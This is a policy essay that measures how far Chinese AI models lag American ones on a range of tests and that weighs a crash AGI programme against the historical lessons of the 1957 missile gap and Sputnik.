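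Real scores jump whenever a company releases a model, so the lag does too. For example, the leader's best model might score 150 until 1 June, when a new one scores 157, and on 1 October a third scores 160. If the follower releases a model on 1 October that scores 155, the leader was last at or below that level on 31 May, and the lag is four months. If the follower's model scores 157, the lag is one day. The lag also grows by a day each day the follower releases nothing, so a figure taken on the day of a release will be lower than an average over the year.

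Epoch AI compared China and the United States this way for every day from 2023 to December 2025, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The gap was longest at the start, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. In December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months. American companies built every model that led the index in those three years.

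### The 2026 measurements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, uses a method from school examinations. It rates the difficulty of each task and the capability of each model, and the difference between the two ratings determines how likely the model is to solve the task. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in cyber, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

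The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, in cyber work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result for cyber. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that the comparison used 70 narrow tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6, and the gap was somewhat longer on extended exercises.

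Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a later cyber result from 16 October, in which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The 80,000 Hours article, from late 2026, puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Its author thinks safety may require slowing AI down, but the figure is close to the others.

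| Measured by | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, many tests | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
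| AISI | July 2026 | Chinese open models and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

### Open models and Chinese models

Epoch AI's result for January to May 2026 compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best open models were four months behind on average and eight points lower on the index. Epoch used a generous rule to measure the lag: it redrew its test results at random many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the draws. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. That is closer to the roughly seven months it would take to gain eight points at 14 points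 a year.

Comparing Chinese models with American ones usually gives a similar answer to comparing open models with closed ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. However, Alibaba offers its Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service, and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In April 2026 the choice of comparison hardly mattered, because the open Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored higher than Qwen 3.6 Plus. But if an American company published its best model, the gap between open and closed models would disappear, while China's own models would be as far behind as before. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the gap between open and closed models would widen without China falling further behind.

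### One model, four lags

Estimates of how far behind GLM-5.2 was ranged from two to six months. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. AISI estimated a lag of 4.3 months in cyber alone, and CAISI's overall comparison implies a lag of six months.

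Tuning models to tests explains part of the spread. Developers can train a model on public test questions or very similar ones, which raises its score more than its general ability. CAISI keeps one of its software tests, PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, unpublished. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a well-known public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On three public mathematics contests, GLM-5.2 was within two points of GPT-5.5 because both models got almost everything right.

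The tests DeepSeek chose to report put its V4 Pro model about two months behind, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. DeepSeek could have reached its figure without cheating, because any company will report the tests its model does well on. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

CAISI may also be biased, because Trump's plan to win the AI race directed it to evaluate Chinese models. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where a bad configuration would have lowered the model's scores, but it checked for errors by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two tests. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. The American and British institutes both rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as comparable to those of the same version of Claude.

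### Computing power and the controls on it

The American lead is largest in computing power. 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 to 1. Rhodium forecast a ratio of 6 to 1 for 2027 without strict controls, but it counts the computing power Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad, so the two figures probably measure different things. By either figure, China's lag is surprisingly small for such a large American advantage.

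Part of the explanation is that matching an existing model takes far less computing than building the first one of its kind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released six and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about one eighty-sixth as much computation to train Kimi K2.5 as xAI used to train Grok 4. Epoch marks its figure for Grok 4 as speculative, and xAI may have been unusually wasteful, but Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is still 11 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5.

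Methods improve with time, which helps every follower. Chinese companies may also have used distillation, which means training on American models' answers. The House committees complained of this practice, though several of the companies deny relying on it. If they do rely on it, their lag depends partly on how freely American companies let outsiders query their best models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published in late November, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October.

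Export controls put pressure on the supply of chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it could no longer get as many advanced chips after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting them abroad. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, thinks Chinese skill at getting results from domestic hardware raises doubts about whether the controls are useful.

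The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and Chinese models have mostly stayed within a year of American ones since then. This stable lag does not show that the controls failed, because Chinese companies were renting restricted chips abroad for much of that time, and nobody knows how close they would have come with as many chips as they wanted. The delays at Z.ai are the best evidence that the controls are slowing Chinese companies, but that evidence is recent and second-hand.

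### Customers and armed forces

American companies also lead in revenue and users. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. Lea expects that Chinese AI could remain unprofitable until 2030 because of a price war among the developers of more than 1,100 models.

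Those low prices are also China's strength. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, and the House committees found that American companies were building on Chinese models because of their low cost. So China leads in freely available models, and the United States leads in paid ones. Revenue is a poor measure of how much factories use AI. The US-China commission thinks China is building an advantage there, but it bases this view more on reasoning about data collection than on measured results.

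Military adoption is the hardest of these to judge, because neither government publishes a full account of what its forces use. The Chinese military contracts that the commission cited in 2024 were from 2020, too old to show who leads now.

Cyber tests come closest to a military measure. In July the American and British institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. The Decoder reported that UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest leading models but ahead of GLM-5.2. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation. American companies block much of the cyber work their public models could do, which would presumably leave a rival less to copy.

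### Whether the gap is narrowing

People who think China is catching up can cite AISI's estimate of the gap, which fell from six to ten months to four to seven, and CAISI's estimates of eight months in April and six in June. They can also cite Lea's report of 5 October, which put the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a public set of tests, compared with 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3 looked better still. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

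Lea's figure is the weakest of these. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, but scores crowd together near the top of a scale, and a gap in per cent has no fixed relation to a gap in months. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. CAISI's change from eight months to six is better evidence, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on the unpublished PortBench, against 44 for V4 Pro.

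The case that the gap is growing also has problems. Epoch's average lag for open models rose only from three months in its October 2025 study to four in May 2026. Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, but this was a forecast of the possible effect of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation. The article also describes Epoch's six to seven months as a gap in "intelligence", but Epoch's October result was for cyber skills.

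Tom's Hardware also compared scores on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. In June, GLM-5.2 had been nine points behind the best American model on the same index. Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, and the top Chinese score fell from 51 to 47 although the models had improved, so the increase from nine points to 18 does not show that the gap doubled.

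The gap can also stay the same in months while growing in points. Epoch found that models without a reasoning step had improved by only 6 points a year. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at that rate and about eight at the present one, so if China stays seven months behind while progress speeds up by that much, the gap in ability more than doubles.

In the 2026 measurements, China's lag ranges from four to eight months, and the figure depends more on the choice of test than on the date. The lag seems to have stayed near half a year, or slightly more, since the middle of 2024. The new rule on renting chips abroad dates from 16 November, too late to have affected these measurements.

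### Hidden models and what six months is worth

These comparisons mostly cover publicly available models. Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger because leading American companies do not always release their best models. CAISI's results give an idea of how much larger. On a test of writing working attacks on the Chrome browser's code, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, scored 57 per cent.

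China may have hidden models too, as Kuiken assumes. A Chinese company trying to win customers by catching up with OpenAI has good reason to show its best work, but a model built for the army would not appear on any leaderboard, so tests of released models cannot settle whether hidden ones exist.

A six-month lag may matter little for most weapons, because armed forces take years to buy them and learn to use them. The country that was behind could have the better model by the time a system entered service. The lag would matter more if AI were speeding up its own development, or in cyber operations, where an attacker can use a model the day it is finished.

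A follower may only need a model that is good enough, even in cyber operations. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. On 29 October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, at about $1,000 a time, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, with skills that the best closed models had more than half a year earlier.

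## Where the comparison with 1957 holds and where it fails

People who cite the missile gap want Washington to check that a threat is real before spending on it, while those who cite Sputnik want it to spend before the threat is obvious. Others fear China but still think a crash programme would be the wrong response. Some of these disagreements are about when and how a government should respond to a threat, rather than about China.

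### Racing against nobody

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who study catastrophic risks, argued for checking whether a rival is racing before trying to outpace it. They described two cases in which the United States raced and its rival did not. One was the missile buildup driven by fears of a missile gap. The other was the atomic bomb, which many scientists pressed for because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash effort, because his experts expected a bomb to take three or four years and he needed the materials and workers for the war. The Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons into existence sooner, and Soviet spies stole secrets from it.

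Their history of the missile gap is slightly oversimplified. They quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, as saying that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs. That was the true number, but the September estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. They also blame the alarm for hastening the arrival of ICBMs, although Eisenhower had given the missiles the highest priority two years before Sputnik. The alarm had more effect on how many the United States bought.

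Belfield and Ruhl say the scientists of 1942 were "surely right" to start racing, given how little they knew about Germany. A decision to race can therefore be reasonable when it is made, even if it turns out to be a mistake. They recommend gathering intelligence hard and judging it soberly, which the Gaither panel also asked for, though without giving a cost or a date.

They think AI invites this kind of mistake because software is harder to inspect than weapons. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who has warned that a country could fake an advance fairly easily and that others might then spend heavily to match an ability nobody has. In 2022 they could also say that the United States and its allies led in chips, research and talent, and that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in America stayed there. The lead in chips has lasted, but Chinese models now trail by only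 about half a year. Their warning is still a good reply to claims that China is ahead, but a weaker one to claims that it is close.

### Why a leader gets no Sputnik

In 2017 Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called for "a surge of focus and funding" on the scale of the one that followed Sputnik. In *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, he explained that Sputnik had prompted that surge because it showed Americans at once that rocketry mattered and that they were behind in it. No event could show them both things about AI, because they were ahead. China had learned both in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Allen thought that if the United States waited for a shock of its own, it would probably be too late.

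This is a good argument for worrying while one is still ahead. Allen's forecast that China would probably dominate AI without a massive change in American policy was less good. Federal money for AI research outside defence was still in the low billions in 2024, and American companies were still building the best models in 2026. Those companies funded the surge themselves, so Allen may have been right that the country needed one but wrong about who would have to pay for it.

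David Wade, a former chief of staff at the State Department, wrote *American AI has reached its Sputnik moment* for The Hill after DeepSeek's success. He conceded that the United States probably kept a narrow edge, but argued that its rival is much stronger than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet Union was bureaucratic and largely agrarian and had lost 27 million people in the war, yet it built an atomic bomb within five years.

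The economic figures support him. The Gaither panel put Soviet output at a little more than a third of America's, while China's economy, adjusted for its lower prices, is about a third larger than America's. China could pay for the kind of programme that Khrushchev could only boast about. This is the best reason to think that 1957 is too comforting a precedent. But a country's ability to pay for a programme does not show that it is building one, and the Gaither panel inferred one from the other too readily. Wade does something similar when he cites China's 230 large language models, since the total is little guide to the few that come near the frontier.

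The members of the US-China commission (USCC) claim in their 2025 report, quoted by Breaking Defense, that whoever leads in quantum computing and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy". If being second would do that much harm, Kuiken has a point when he says the country should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report a Chinese lead.

The record after 1957 partly supports this. Putting bombers on alert was worth doing even though the Soviet missiles came later than expected, and the education act of 1958 was useful even though the gap was imaginary. But the government knew what each measure would cost and what it would achieve. The commission proposed its AGI programme without a cost estimate or a plan, so the success of the alert does little to support it.

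### What the rival does next

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford, leaves aside whether China is racing and argues that a race would be a bad idea even on the assumptions used to justify it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. But if China knew this, it would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished.

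They can think of only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China has not noticed what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is nobody to race.
- The United States keeps its progress secret, which is unlikely given the data centres, power and people involved.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, so it has no need to attack. The race would then be too close to leave time for safety.

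Amodei wants a lead large enough that some of it can be given up for caution, but if the last of these arguments is right, a lead that large would also be enough to frighten China.

Katzke and Futerman add that a system able to defeat great powers' armies would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and that whoever controlled it could also overpower their own government. They conclude that both countries would prefer restraint if each could trust the other, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table seems to reverse the two payoffs for when only one side races, because, read in the usual way, it would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did. With those two switched, the side that races gets 2 and the side that holds back gets 0.

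If one side thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. Their result depends heavily on the value of 2 for racing alone. If that value were 9, a side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If it were 11, racing would always be better, and inspections could help only if they came with penalties. The dispute is mostly about this value, which people who think the United States could win safely will put high.

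Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, reached a similar conclusion about an American project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because rivals would try to stop the United States from building a weapon that could dominate them. They would see the huge site, spy on it, hack it, and perhaps eventually bomb it. The paper instead proposed that the great powers deter one another by threatening sabotage, while the United States secures its chip supply and keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists. Two months earlier, Alexandr Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI War". The two positions are compatible, because he and Schmidt wanted to win with chips, private companies and military use of AI, and Schmidt's commission had never asked for an AGI project.

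Their objection may apply equally to private projects. American companies are already building the kind of data centres that they say would alarm China. If China would sabotage a government project, it is not obvious why it would tolerate a private one that could produce the same system. Katzke and Futerman face the same difficulty when they argue that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI by its size, because the largest data centres now also serve ordinary customers.

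### Being second may cost less than people think

In 1957 John Foster Dulles complained that the Gaither panel had described only the military part of the contest. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND make much the same complaint about AI in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which describes five races. The United States may narrowly lead in building the best models. Its position is less secure in adopting AI in its armed forces, adopting it in its economy, and supplying the rest of the world with chips and software. They call the fifth a race to the bottom on safety, which the United States and China should both try to avoid. They suggest that the two governments begin by sharing information on AI incidents, as Trump and Xi agreed to do in September 2026.

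Winning only the race to build the best models might not help much, because good models become widely available and whoever uses them best gains the most. An AGI Manhattan Project would put the most effort into that race, where the United States is already ahead.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest version of this argument. He distinguishes a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions through its economy. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he recounts that the United States overtook Britain in productivity although it did not make the most sophisticated machines. In 1907, American factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German ones. Ding expects AI to spread over decades, and he thinks no country can keep a basic technology to itself.

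The year before the USCC proposed the AGI programme, Ding told its commissioners in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023) that people who judged Soviet science by its inventions had overrated it, and that people were making the same mistake with China. He split the measures in the 2020 edition of an international innovation index into two groups. China ranked close to America on inventing, with an average rank of 13.8 against 11.9, but well behind on spreading new technology, at 47.2 against 26.9. He advised the commission to "keep calm" and said that doing nothing new was sometimes a defensible policy.

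He acknowledged an important limit of his testimony, which is that his argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on military power, the whole subject in 1957. Some of his data were also old, including a 2017 ranking that placed China 83rd in access to digital technology. He said Chinese firms were slow to adopt industrial robots, among other things, but Kahl and Mitre say that China now leads the world in installing them.

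Ding's theory, which focuses on adoption, can support alarm as easily as calm. Simon Curtis (2026) accepts it but, unlike Ding, argues in *Beyond the Frontier* that China is pulling ahead in spreading technology, thanks to five-year plans and the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of ports, railways and data networks abroad. He wants a public fund to unlock about a trillion dollars for American infrastructure. His evidence is mostly about what China has built, and he grants that the initiative has had failures, so he shows that China could spread AI widely, not that it has. The USCC's staff also start from Ding's premise when they worry about cheap open models in Chinese factories.

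### The cases side by side

| | Gaither panel, 1957 | NSCAI, 2021 | USCC, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A study of shelters, six months before Sputnik | A 2018 law, after China's 2017 AI plan | An annual report and one commissioner's idea |
| Members | Executives, scientists, former officials, RAND staff | Technology executives and former officials | Former officials and aides, a scholar, a Palantir adviser |
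| Evidence about the rival | Intelligence estimates, with two probable ICBM tests | China's published plan and progress | Public comparisons, none showing a Chinese AGI programme |
| Capability and intention | Assumed hostile aims, and treated what the Soviets could build as probable | Knew the aim, and projected the capability from trends | Assumed the aim |
| Who was ahead | Soviets in missile testing, Americans in bombers | United States | United States |
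| Sum requested | $44 billion over five years | Research funding rising to $32 billion a year | None named |
| Who would spend it | The armed forces and civil defence | Federal agencies, universities and the armed forces | AI and cloud companies, under government contracts |
| Possible check | Photographs, good enough only by 1961 | The state of AI in 2031 | Tests of released models |

The cases are most alike in what each body assumed about the rival's intentions. The Gaither panel assumed Soviet expansionism, and the USCC assumed that China was racing to AGI. According to SpaceNews, the commission's 2024 report credited China's progress to state investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies. The investment and strategies are real, but they do not amount to a plan for AGI.

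Soviet missile plans came from a single government, whereas China's AI comes from companies with different motives. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, Alibaba gives its models away to sell cloud services, DeepSeek did so to attract researchers, and MiniMax earns roughly 70 per cent of its revenue from customers abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee found instead that Beijing uses state money to promote open models in order to make other countries dependent. Both accounts can be true, because a government can subsidise what companies already want to do. But neither describes a government order to build a particular weapon, like the Soviet decision on ICBMs.

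The AI commissions differ from the 1957 panel most in who was ahead and who would pay. They warned of losing a lead they acknowledged the United States had, and private companies were already spending more than either commission asked the government for. Eisenhower refused a Manhattan Project for missiles partly because it would disrupt work already under way, and that objection is stronger for AI.

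The two cases also differ in secrecy. Nobody outside the government could read the Gaither Report until the 1970s, so a critic in 1957 would have had only newspaper leaks to rely on. The USCC holds about six hearings a year, as Kuiken explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, and publishes its findings. Garrison Lovely could therefore search the 2024 report for evidence of a Chinese AGI programme on the day it came out.

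### Launchers, models and data centres

By late 1961, analysts could use satellite photographs to count Soviet launchers and forecast the next year's number, but not to tell how well the missiles worked.

Testers can download a Chinese open-weight AI model and measure its abilities within weeks, so outsiders know far more about China's best public models than the CIA knew about the R-7 missile. But a model that a company has trained and not released can't be photographed as a missile can, because it is a file, and copying it costs almost nothing.

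Khrushchev claimed missiles he did not have, and his listeners could not check. Testers can now catch a Chinese company that exaggerates what its model can do. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek's tests and the American government's differed by about half a year on how far the model lagged. Cummings's warning about faked advances applies mainly to systems that outsiders cannot use, such as military ones. A government could also do the opposite of Khrushchev and hide a strong model. It would keep the advantage of surprise, but it could not use the model to deter anyone.

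The closest AI equivalent of a missile launcher is a large data centre, which takes time to build and is visible to satellites. Katzke and Futerman therefore say that satellites could help verify an agreement. Satellite images are a weaker check on AI than they were on missiles, because a launcher has one purpose, while a data centre can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, including Malaysia, according to UA.News, so images of China would miss part of the computing power they use. A full count would require customer records from data centres across Asia. Even that would leave wide uncertainty about how capable the models are, since Moonshot came close to the leading companies with a small fraction of their computing power. Katzke and Futerman concede that better methods, or training spread over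 many sites, would make an agreement harder to verify.

### Leads that grow and leads that leak

A missile lead was dangerous because it might allow a disarming surprise attack. Such an attack would have required enough accurate missiles to hit every bomber base at once, and the danger shrank once bombers were on alert and missiles were in submarines.

Nobody knows whether there is such a threshold for AI or where it lies. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would be decisive only if it could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. That is RAND's old question about what survives an attack, and a lead in chatbots or coding tools does not change the answer. By that definition, a lead in AI is not yet decisive against a country with missile submarines that nobody can find, though it might matter in other ways.

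An AI lead might also grow by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI that does AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. If that tripled the speed of research, a constant six-month lag would come to mean three times as large a gap in ability. Missile leads did not grow this way, because an ICBM does not help to design a better one.

American advances might also leak to China. The House committees think Chinese companies owe much of their apparent progress to training on American models' answers, and a thief could also steal a model itself. In either case, American companies would pay for each advance and Chinese companies would follow a few months later at a fraction of the cost, so an American crash programme would speed up both countries.

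Katzke and Futerman argue in a footnote that slow gains in AI would spread abroad before any country could get far ahead, and would give rivals time to interfere. So only a very fast jump would produce a decisive lead, and such a jump would also leave developers the least time to keep control of what they had built. This seems right, but it leaves out a lead that grows quickly enough to matter in trade or hacking without being decisive in war. Many people who want the United States to hurry have that kind of lead in mind.

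### When it pays to act on an alarm

The arguments so far fit into one inequality. Acting on an alarm pays if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C* + *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and *r* is the share of that loss that acting would avoid. *C* is the cost of acting, and *D* is the harm from the rival's reaction. The left side is the loss the country can expect to avoid by acting. If it acts, it bears both *C* and *D* whether or not the threat is real.

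Suppose the chance is 10 per cent, the loss would be $10 trillion, and a crash programme costing $300 billion would avoid half of it. These numbers are invented, as is the figure for the rival's reaction.

| | Rival does not react | Rival reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided (*p* × *L* × *r*) | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Cost of the programme (*C*) | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Harm from the reaction (*D*) | 0 | $400 billion |
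| Net result | Gain of $200 billion | Loss of $200 billion |
| Chance of a real threat needed to break even | 6% | 14% |

Belfield and Ruhl dispute *p*. Ding mostly disputes *L*, as do Kahl and Mitre, because a country that is second to invent something may lose little if it adopts it quickly. Eisenhower's objection to a Manhattan Project for missiles concerned *r*, because a new organisation that disrupts existing work avoids less of the loss. A lead that leaks also lowers *r*. Hendrycks and colleagues dispute *D*, as do Katzke and Futerman. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes one possible source of *D*, a crisis over Taiwan that an AI race tips into war. People who want to mobilise rarely give *D* a value, which amounts to setting it at zero.

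They usually reply that *L* is enormous. Kuiken spoke of a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", and if *L* is large enough, even a tiny *p* justifies almost any programme. But *L* and *D* are connected, because if coming second would be a disaster for the United States, it would be one for China too, which gives China more reason to stop the programme by force. If the loss is ten times larger, at $100 trillion, the left side rises to $5 trillion. But a 5 per cent chance of a war that also costs $100 trillion adds $5 trillion to the right side, so the programme still does not pay. A larger *L* strengthens the case for racing only if the expected cost of the rival's reaction rises by less than the left side does.

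When both sides of the inequality are catastrophes, the cost in money hardly matters. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government on the verge of building superintelligence thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The government also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the Chinese chance below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. The example assumes that building first removes the whole Chinese danger, so that *r* is 1. If it removed only half, the two choices would be equally bad.

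The inequality assumes a choice between acting now and never acting, but in 1957 the government could also find out whether the threat was real before deciding. With the invented numbers that include a reaction, a government that knew for certain and acted only if the threat was real would have a 10 per cent chance of gaining $4.3 trillion, which is the $5 trillion saved minus the $700 billion paid. Its average gain would be $430 billion, far more than satellites cost, while acting without finding out would lose an average of $200 billion.

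Kuiken objects that the answer may come too late. Even if waiting halved what the programme can save, finding out first would still be worth $180 billion if the rival would react. If the rival would not react, finding out first would be worth $220 billion, only slightly more than the $200 billion from acting at once. His case for not waiting is therefore strongest for measures that the rival would hardly notice, and weakest for a Manhattan Project.

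A government can also adopt only part of a programme. Suppose that a disarming Soviet attack would have cost the United States $1 trillion, about twice its 1957 output, and that each set of measures would have avoided half the loss, ignoring any Soviet reaction. The $200 million that the Pentagon proposed for the bombers' alert and dispersal in 1959 would have been worth spending if the chance of an attack was above 0.04 per cent. The threshold was nearly 4 per cent for the panel's "highest value" measures, at $19 billion, and almost 9 per cent for the full $44 billion programme. Eisenhower could therefore be right to put the bombers on alert even if he doubted the panel's forecast.
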